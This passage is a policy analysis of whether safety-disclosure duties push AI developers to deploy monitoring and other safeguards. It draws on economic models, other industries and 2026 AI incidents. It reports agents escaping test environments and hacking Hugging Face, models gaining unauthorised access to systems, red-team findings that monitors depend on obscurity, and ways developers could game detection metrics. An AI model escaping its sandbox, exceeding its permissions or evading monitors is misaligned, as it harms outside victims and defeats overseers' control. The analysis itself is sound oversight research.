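The term I can be large even when r is small. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits and the loss of commercial secrets among the costs to a developer that reports safety information. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability that arises from reporting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on AI risk modelling also favoured safe harbours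 and warned that, without protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing developers' names from some reports before other developers see them. That would reduce I, but it would also reduce V, because nobody can reward an anonymous developer for having a good monitoring tool.

V depends on whether readers act on what they learn. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and whether to pay to check on its developer. Suppose a developer earns 10 for each round in which a user adopts its system, safety costs it 3, and it pays a penalty of 1 for being unsafe. These numbers are invented, but the payoff structure follows the paper. If users never check, the safe developer makes 7 a round and the unsafe one makes 9. If users check and leave after one bad round, the unsafe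 developer averages 0.9 a round over ten rounds.

Once users' checks have made most developers safe, users who stop paying to check are better off than those who continue, and being unsafe becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe systems become widespread only when the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. On this account, a disclosure duty helps by making checks cheaper, but it must be combined with a penalty.

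Developers also change what they show readers when those readers are inattentive. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that as more people use AI, companies have an incentive to invest in cues of trustworthiness rather than disclosures users could verify. A polished safety page might then earn a developer as much as a real monitoring tool and cost less.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

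Developers may disclose information even if no law requires it, if readers assume the worst about anything left out. Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) presents a sales model in which buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result that year in a paper on warranties and disclosure.

Suppose five developers have monitoring tools that catch 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of staged attacks. If all five stay silent, readers assume each tool catches the average, 70 percent. The developers with 90 and 80 percent are better than that, so they publish. Readers now know that the silent developers average 60, so the one with 70 percent publishes too. That lowers the average of the remaining two to 55, and the developer with 60 percent publishes. The one with 50 percent has no reason to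 publish, but readers can work out its figure anyway.

If this argument holds, a developer can't hide a poor monitoring tool for long, so it has a reason to improve the tool even if no law requires disclosure. But when California passed SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily and that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance examples, quotes this finding alongside the example of the French developer Mistral, whose documents for its Mixtral models gave benchmark scores but little on safety testing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI suppliers can highlight good benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks.

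Unravelling requires claims that readers can verify. A detection rate of 90 percent is hard to verify without seeing the attacks used in the test, and a developer can raise the rate by choosing easier attacks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that leading developers rarely test their models both with and without safeguards, use no standard methods, and often publish results too vague to inform policy. If a company tests a model only with its safeguards running, readers can't tell whether a good result comes from the safeguards or from the model's limited abilities.

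Full disclosure also requires that publishing cost little. Suppose that publishing costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 12 points on its detection rate. The two best still publish, but the developer with 70 percent does not, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 58, while readers credit the three silent developers with 60. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that an equilibrium in which every firm discloses exists if and only if the cost practically never exceeds the value of what the firm has to show. Small costs therefore need not prevent unravelling. For AI developers, a headline figure costs little to publish, but a list of missed attacks or a full incident log could cost a great deal.

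Finally, readers need to be able to tell when a developer is withholding information. If some developers have never measured their detection rate, the developer whose rate is 50 percent can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Silence about incidents is even harder to interpret, because a developer that has had none looks the same as one that has hidden several.

*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that even when disclosure is free and verifiable, a firm may hide its product's quality, whether high or low, if the product has several attributes and customers want different things. A monitoring tool that reads everything a customer types could easily divide customers this way. Some would pay extra for it, and others would leave to protect their confidential data.

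A disclosure duty can fix some of these failures. If every developer must report a detection rate, readers know when one is missing, and omitting it is illegal rather than merely ambiguous. But verifying the rate still requires someone to see the staged attacks or run new ones, which is why the confidential reviewer in the table can be worth nearly as much to the developer as an attentive public (a V of 3 compared with 4).

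### One developer or all of them

A developer that discloses alone may look worse than rivals that have had more incidents. If it reports three incidents and its competitors publish nothing, some customers will conclude that it has the least safe model. Suppose this doubles rI in the attentive-public case, from 1.5 to 3. The developer then compares 6 with 7 and doesn't deploy the tool. If all developers had to disclose, rI would return to 1.5 and the tool would be worth deploying again.

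Common rules should also make V more reliable, because readers can compare 90 percent at one company with 70 percent at another if both use the same test. But a developer that would have earned praise for being open no longer earns it once everyone has to disclose. A universal duty rewards good safeguards more than it rewards candour, and it is likely to be worst for a developer that was open about mediocre safeguards.

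Developers can try to arrange this among themselves. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. They also describe a bond that a company would pay on joining and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. The bond would make leaving expensive, but joining is voluntary, and the developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to join.

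*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the race between AI companies. In the model, when one company alone adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow down only part of the way. A common rule works better, but how much better depends on what it requires. Making every company devote a 25 percent share to safety lowers the risk from racing from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, whereas coordinating their pace lowers it to 4.1 percent. The model does not include disclosure, but its results suggest that even if a duty to disclose led every developer to deploy a monitoring tool, most of the danger could remain if they all kept racing.

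### Can information about rivals make things worse?

Competitors also learn from disclosures. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (*Racing to the Precipice*, 2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and found that more information about the competitors could increase the danger.

In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

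With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

- 0 percent if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own;
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own;
- 42 percent if each team knows both.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When both teams' capabilities are public, a strong leader will cut safety to stay ahead of a rival that is nearly as strong, but if the gap is wide, it can be careful and still stay ahead.

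The result depends on the assumptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, which makes capability matter less and risk-taking matter more, the formulas give a risk of 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck, so the highest score does not always win. They find that public information is less risky than private unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. So the warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies best to a close race in which the developers believe that the winner takes everything.

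Both models concern information about capability, but a safety case also contains information about safeguards. In the coding agent's case, the results on the 40 proxy tasks would help a rival judge how far ahead the developer is, while the monitoring tool's detection rate would reveal much less. Disclosing an inability argument therefore gives competitors more of the information that is dangerous in these models than disclosing a control argument does.

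Information about rivals' safety choices could still lead companies to copy unsafe ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback. The 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and more likely to return to safe development after their opponent had played safe. If companies behave in the same way, disclosing that a leading developer has no monitoring tool might encourage others to drop theirs, while disclosing a good detection rate might encourage them to keep theirs. The evidence for this is thin. The finding about opponents came from exploratory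 analysis, and the experiment's preregistered hypotheses, on the level of risk and on people's attitudes to risk, were not supported.

There is also a case for letting rivals see each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that each fear the other will press ahead if they slow down. In one strategy it describes, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either the research or the rival catches up. The leader can follow this strategy only if it knows how far its rival has got. Without some disclosure of capability, it might stop too late or be afraid to stop at all.

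Regulators could receive capability results that competitors do not. Kolt and colleagues propose a division of this kind, in which only governments receive details of how a developer trains its models. But under their proposal, participating rivals would also receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, so that everyone can prepare for the risks. In a close race, a rival could also use that evidence to judge how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

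## What happened when other industries had to disclose their safety records?

A duty to disclose makes a safeguard more attractive only if readers reward the safeguard enough to cover the costs of disclosing. Economists have studied this in older industries by comparing firms that faced publicity with similar firms that did not. American mines, workplaces and water suppliers broke fewer safety rules after the publicity. Heart surgeons' published results also improved, but partly because they avoided the sickest patients, who ended up worse off.

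### Who read the records, and what they could do

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets. The clause required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to list their serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, American companies had four business days to announce it to investors.

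All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects the mines, had kept a database of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000. It usually posted inspection results within a day, but hardly anyone looked at them.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to make these reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not in a 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent in the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13 percent. In coal mines, workers also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017),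 reports the same pattern. The fall in injuries and the slower production both suggest that the mines really became safer and that this cost their owners money.

On the agency's website, a mine often appeared under the name of a subsidiary, so anyone who wanted a company's whole record had to piece it together. Publishing the same facts in financial reports helped because the reports collected everything under the parent company's name, and its top managers had to sign them. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent around the announcement of an imminent danger, and mutual funds cut their holdings, with the largest cuts by funds that promised socially responsible investment. Investors reacted more strongly to citations that companies announced than to those that appeared only on the agency's website.

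The disaster might have frightened large companies into being more careful even without the new reports. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at a law that Congress passed in 2006 after other mining deaths, which applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to that law in the same way, so publicity more likely explains the difference after 2010.

In other workplaces, the most important readers of safety disclosures were probably workers. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A site with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous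 as one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first appeared in the news. Johnson used this difference to isolate the effect of the publicity.

In Johnson's 2017 working paper, one press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at other sites in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents at those sites also became rarer. Johnson estimated in the working paper that OSHA would have needed at least 40 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance, a figure he called conservative. The estimate in the published version is 210.

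OSHA had published nothing about these neighbours, which apparently improved to avoid being named next. They improved only where labour unions were strong, even if their own workers had no union. Johnson infers that managers feared workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. A belief that OSHA was inspecting more sites nearby would not explain this difference, because it would also have worried managers where unions were weak.

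AI developers also depend on staff who could make demands. Johnson told the American Economic Association that workers at companies such as Google already use social media to publicise bad practices. But the workers in his study wanted protection from injuries to themselves. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not work for the developer, and its staff may also own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed.

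Customers have less power over a water supplier, which usually has a local monopoly. Since the late 1990s, American suppliers have had to produce an annual customer report listing any violations of drinking water standards, and those serving 10,000 people or more must mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Before the requirement, the large systems averaged about one violation every two years. The mailed reports reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

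The two economists explained the effect differently in their earlier and later work. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a summary of the Massachusetts study, they suggested that suppliers feared political pressure. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything by compiling the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. They then helped extend the study to the whole country. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) found that health violations fell by about 33 percent and that the reduction lasted at least four years. Most of the reduction came from having to disclose at all, whether by mail or in a local newspaper. Suppliers also responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income or politics. The paper concludes that suppliers most likely learned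 from measuring and reporting their performance and then changed their procedures, but it has no data on those procedures, so this remains a guess.

The disagreement matters for AI because it affects whether a safety case must be read to be useful. If suppliers improved because preparing a report taught them something, the developer of the coding agent might improve its monitoring tool just from having to measure and record the detection rate, even if nobody read the result. But an unread safety case would change nothing if suppliers improved because they feared how customers would react.

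### Better numbers, worse care

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients had been, but a surgeon can learn things from examining a patient that aren't recorded in a database. A surgeon who expected a patient to do worse than the formula predicted had a reason to refuse to operate.

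*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. To measure the effect on patients, Dranove and colleagues compared elderly people who went to hospital with a heart attack in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They studied everyone with a heart attack, not just those who had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom they operate on.

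Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier on average than before. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by about 4 to 5 percent relative to other states. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. Less ill heart attack patients had more bypass operations than before, while sicker ones had no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties, an alternative treatment in which doctors widen the blocked artery with a small balloon. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Hospitals also spent more on both groups of heart attack patients.

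After the report cards were introduced, the death rate within a year among patients who had bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues argue that it fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. Earlier researchers had credited the report cards with improving care, but they had studied only patients who had the surgery.

One benefit was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and it acknowledges that they might do more good in the long run, as poor surgeons leave or improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that draws on this study and a later one, concludes that surgeons improve their care and select their patients only when the report cards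 are public. If so, a confidential reader would weaken the incentive to improve care as well as the incentive to select patients.

Some water suppliers also improved their reported results without improving the water. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling out*, studied monthly tests for bacteria at more than 500 Massachusetts systems and found that some took extra samples to avoid a violation. If a rule allows 5 percent of samples to be contaminated, a supplier with 3 bad samples out of 50 has broken it. But if the supplier takes ten more samples and all are clean, the share falls to exactly 5 percent, which the rule allows. Without the extra samples, the systems would have had significantly more violations. The structure of the rule created the incentive to oversample, and some of the oversampling happened before the annual reports began. Baker and colleagues could not check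 for oversampling nationally because the records were on paper, in more than 46,000 separate systems.

The developer of the coding agent could use the same trick. If its red team added 200 crude attacks to the original 200, and the monitoring tool caught all the new ones, the detection rate would rise from 90 to 95 percent, even though the tool would still miss the same 20 attacks.

The developer could also leave its riskiest work out of the safety case, much as surgeons turned away their riskiest patients. Those patients were still ill, whereas a developer that stops letting its agent work on critical code removes a danger, which is what a regulator would want. But the danger remains if engineers do the same work with an experimental model that no safety case covers, even though the developer's record improves.

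### The cases behind California's law

The lawmakers who wrote SB 53 relied on looser historical comparisons. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI bill, Governor Newsom asked three prominent academics to help the state develop an approach to AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) three months before SB 53 became law. The report draws its main lessons from tobacco, fossil fuels and the internet.

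Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. In 1966 the federal government made them print a warning on cigarette packs, but it said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this weak wording and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits brought out more of the evidence. The largest manufacturers settled with the states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

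Fossil fuel companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers projected future global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to a later study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Both stories show how much harm a company can do by keeping what it knows to itself. They are weaker evidence of what a disclosure duty would have achieved, because there was no comparable group of companies under such a duty. The companies in both stories also already had the damaging research, so a duty to disclose would have exposed it. An AI developer that has never measured how many attacks its monitoring tool misses has no such results to disclose.

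The cigarette warning is closer to a test of disclosure, and its results were disappointing. Bommasani and colleagues argue that stronger warnings could have changed people's behaviour much more, and that the weaker federal rules overrode states that wanted to go further. Required documents could fail in the same way if companies largely decide what goes in them, and the transparency reports under SB 53 carry some of this risk.

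Information about the internet's security weaknesses was available, but too few people acted on it. Researchers had described weaknesses in computer networks years before 1988, when a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the basic design alone. Mine safety records named the owner, and investors could sell the owner's shares. Publicity put less pressure on anyone to fix the internet's weaknesses because no single company was responsible for them.

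The working group concluded that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that outsiders need to verify companies' claims. It also warned against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Its shorter list of successes includes pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. But building codes and seat belt rules mainly govern what companies build, so they are poor evidence about the effects of disclosure alone.

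### From counting violations to judging arguments

The economists could detect a change of 11 or 13 percent because the events they counted were common. Inspectors issued a citation about once every ten hours at the mines in the study, and there were more than 26,000 mines. AI catastrophes are far too rare for anyone to detect a change of that size. If ten developers each ran a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe every year, together they would cause about one catastrophe per century. If a disclosure duty halved the risk, they would cause about one every two centuries, and nobody could tell from the record that the duty had worked.

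Smaller incidents are more common, but perhaps still too rare for a 13 percent reduction to be detectable. If the whole industry had 20 serious incidents a year, a reduction of that size would leave about 17, and the number could easily vary by four or five from year to year by chance.

Choosing a comparison group is just as difficult. The water study could use the 10,000-customer threshold because there were many suppliers on each side of it. SB 53 also has a revenue threshold, but very few frontier developers are near it, and those below it differ from those above it in many other ways. A researcher could compare companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice with those that refused, but the companies chose whether to sign, and those that refused may already have had different safeguards.

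In the mines, workplaces and water systems, readers learned how often a company had broken government rules. They could compare a mining company that had 40 serious citations with one that had 4, even if they knew nothing about mine ventilation. Safety cases are much harder to compare because one developer may make an inability argument and another a control argument, with different scopes and thresholds. An investor who wanted to sell shares in the less safe company would first have to decide which argument was weaker.

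A developer can also respond to criticism of its safety case by improving the argument without improving the safeguard. Better prose, a narrower claim or a more favourable assumption might satisfy a reader who lacks the time or knowledge to test the argument. A mine owner, by contrast, could not undo an injury by describing it differently. After the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, a British review found that even a long, expert safety case can miss a fatal fault.

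These results also provide very little evidence about confidential disclosure, where a regulator reads a developer's unredacted safety case for the first time and the public sees nothing. In the mines, workplaces and water systems, the government already had the information, because its inspectors had found the violations or the suppliers had reported them. Firms changed their behaviour when investors, workers or customers could see the information too. The studies therefore measure what publicity adds once a regulator is informed.

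If anything, disclosure could have a larger effect through regulators in the AI case. The AI Office in Brussels may learn facts about a monitoring tool that it could not otherwise discover, whereas mine inspectors learned nothing from the owners' financial reports. But those inspectors could already fine or close a mine. A regulator that receives a safety case and can do little about it may have no more influence than the mine agency's unread website had over investors.

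### The AI measures that come closest

Of the figures that AI developers produce, incident counts most resemble the citations and injuries recorded in these studies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend collecting reports of harm after a model's release, known as adverse event reporting, partly because testing before release cannot catch everything. If many developers reported small incidents under the same definitions, researchers could look for trends without waiting for a catastrophe.

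The trouble is that a developer with better monitoring finds more incidents. Mines had no such problem with inspections, because the government had to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Suppose that one company monitors a fifth of its internal use and finds 3 incidents, while another monitors everything and finds 9. If the first company's unmonitored use is much like the rest, it had about 15. A public ranking by incident count would reward it for not looking. (Aviation encourages people to report problems partly by keeping some reports confidential.)

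Reporting the share of internal use that a company monitors would correct for some of this. That measure resembles one type of violation in the water data, in which a supplier fails to follow a required treatment method, whether or not anyone finds contaminated water. A developer's logs would contain thousands of sessions, so the share could change measurably within weeks. An auditor could check it by sampling sessions and looking for the monitoring tool's record of each. Who pays the auditor may matter, as it did in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

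A company could also easily score well on this measure without monitoring effectively. A tool that reads every session and almost never flags anything would score 100 percent. The company could also decide that certain experiments do not count as internal use. A regulator would need to define internal use in advance, and would do better to require separate figures for the riskiest access, such as permission to change critical code or reach the open internet.

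Detection rates are closer to what readers want to know, but they look better when the attacks are easier, just as surgeons' death rates looked better when their patients were healthier. Developers have no agreed way to adjust for the difficulty of a staged attack, whereas doctors had a common, if imperfect, formula to adjust for illness. An external reviewer could address this by running the same attacks against every developer's tool and keeping them secret, so that nobody could train a tool to recognise them. The results would still depend on how well those attacks matched what each company's models do.

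A detection rate is most useful alongside the share of use that a company monitors. If attacks are spread evenly across all use, a tool that catches 90 percent of the attacks it monitors but covers only 60 percent of use will catch 54 percent of all attacks. A tool that catches 70 percent and covers all use would protect the company better, although it would look worse in a report that gave only the detection rate.

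## Have disclosures by AI developers changed the safeguards they deploy?

Nobody appears to have compared AI developers that had to disclose their safety evidence with similar developers that did not. The evidence is a handful of decisions with known dates, mostly at Anthropic and OpenAI. A disclosure made after a decision cannot have caused it, although the expectation of having to disclose might have.

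In most of these cases, a public commitment, an outside test or an incident explains the new safeguard better than a disclosure does. The clearest effect of a disclosure was on a competitor. After OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that it had missed three break-ins by its models.

### A public commitment at Anthropic

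Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set out which protections the company would need before its models reached given levels of danger. In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with a third version, Holden Karnofsky described how the policy had worked in practice. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, advised the executive in charge of the policy, and led the rewrite. He was therefore defending his own work, but he presented his views as his own rather than the company's and was frank about what had gone wrong.

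Karnofsky's best example of success concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic uses classifiers to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to these jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Inventing the classifiers was the smaller part of the job. Engineers also had to build them into the production systems, keep their running costs low and update them. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get partners who sold the model on other platforms to run the same classifiers. These people had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that the leadership had announced publicly, so anyone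 who put it at risk could expect to be challenged.

Anthropic gives the same reason for publishing its current safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says many of these goals need people in different departments to coordinate.

All this results from commitment and would happen even if outsiders never saw a test result. But Karnofsky also describes a smaller effect of disclosure. When Anthropic switched on the protections in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought they met its standard. To write the report, staff collected information from all over the company and learned where the protections were weakest. Since then, when someone has proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This is probably the most direct evidence that a developer has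 kept a safeguard strong because it expected to publish something about it. But it is one employee's impression, and he doesn't say how many changes staff dropped for this reason.

The policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to spend more on protecting its model weights, especially on limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this displaced many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by Anthropic's own skilled engineers, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

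The next safety level posed a bigger problem because it seemed to require protection against attacks by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing development or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had reached the threshold would have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not reached it or that the protections were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His remedy in the new policy was to replace the implied promise to pause with published goals that were ambitious but achievable. He admits that it is an open question whether these goals will motivate people as strongly.

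Even in the successful case, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on some 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Karnofsky was writing about nine months into that gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, explains that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively changed a risk rating for the worse. The public commitment had led Anthropic to build the classifiers and deploy them to customers, but had not ensured that they ran everywhere. Publication didn't close the gap either, since Anthropic disclosed it in August, about four months after it had ended. It is unclear whether preparing the risk report helped anyone to find it.

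### Tests by outsiders

Outside tests have a more visible effect, because a tester reports a specific weakness and the developer either fixes it or does not.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the public knew of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports in general terms that the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and that the company used the findings to improve its classifiers. One finding was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of patching the single fault. OpenAI has also given government testers access to unreleased safeguards.

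Anthropic gave the testers details of its safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities and the scores that the classifiers assigned. Anthropic says this let them concentrate on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". So confidential disclosure probably improved the safeguards by making the tests better. The public summary came after the repairs and so did not contribute to them.

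METR carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in early 2026, when its researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. He had substantial access to internal information and staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them, one within a day of its discovery. METR says none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk. Rein expected the system to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack.

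Anthropic received a 26-page report on the exercise, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covers agents at Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the public more detail in May. The one-day repair clearly came before that publication. It is less clear whether the other patches did, and if Anthropic knew METR would publish, it had a reason to patch quickly.

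Rein also warned that a substantial part of his confidence in the monitoring depended on obscurity, because he expected that misaligned agents with full knowledge of the system could get away with critical attacks. This is a real example of the effectiveness a monitoring tool would lose through disclosure, which is S in the rule for deploying a safeguard. It supports showing the system to a tester like Rein but keeping the details from the public, including off the web pages on which models train.

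In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, which they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Publication can't have prompted these patches, because OpenAI had already made them, but it did reveal that nobody outside the company had checked them.

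### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In March 2026, well before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI publicly described an internal monitoring tool that reviewed its coding agents' conversations within 30 minutes of their completion. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that the tool had flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, and that about 1,000 conversations had triggered alerts of moderate severity. The tool covered "all standard internal deployments", but the attack came from agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, part of the research work on which OpenAI had focused its monitoring much less. A favourable disclosure about one part of a company can give readers too good an impression of the rest, and this one did not lead OpenAI to extend the tool in time.

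The company also had warnings that only its own staff could see. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. A cybersecurity monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

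Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility and promised a technical report. It later brought in METR and Redwood to assess how the models had behaved. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI published the promised report on 26 August.

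OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists the safeguards the company had changed by then. It had extended its monitoring of models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works) from internal coding to training and evaluations, and aimed to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The most severe alerts now summon staff at any hour. The company was also building ways to halt evaluations across the company and to end them automatically if nobody answered an alert. OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI made the calculation knowing what had happened, and it will be harder to detect the next incident without knowing its signs in advance.

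The attack itself is the obvious cause of these changes, though publicity may have contributed. In May and June, OpenAI knew that its models were getting out of their test environment, but no outsider did, and the evaluation continued. By late July, there was an outside victim and the incident was public, and OpenAI then overhauled its monitoring. The harm and the publicity arrived within days of each other, so the dates can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also says it was developing many of its methods for improving its models' behaviour well before the incident.

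On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its restrictions and used a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had published a 30-minute limit for alerts above a certain severity. If this alert was severe enough, staff took about five times as long as the limit allows. Outsiders can make that comparison only because OpenAI disclosed both the limit and the times.

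OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. It had reacted far less strongly in May, to an escape that did much less harm than the July attack. After July, OpenAI might well have reacted this way even in private. But by then it also had outside reviewers and an attentive public, and a second failure to act would have been hard to explain.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published at the same time, describes how OpenAI used its own agents to attack the new defences, then fixed the previously unknown flaws it found. The September proposal that managers should review a safety case before a training run also followed the same incident.

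### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

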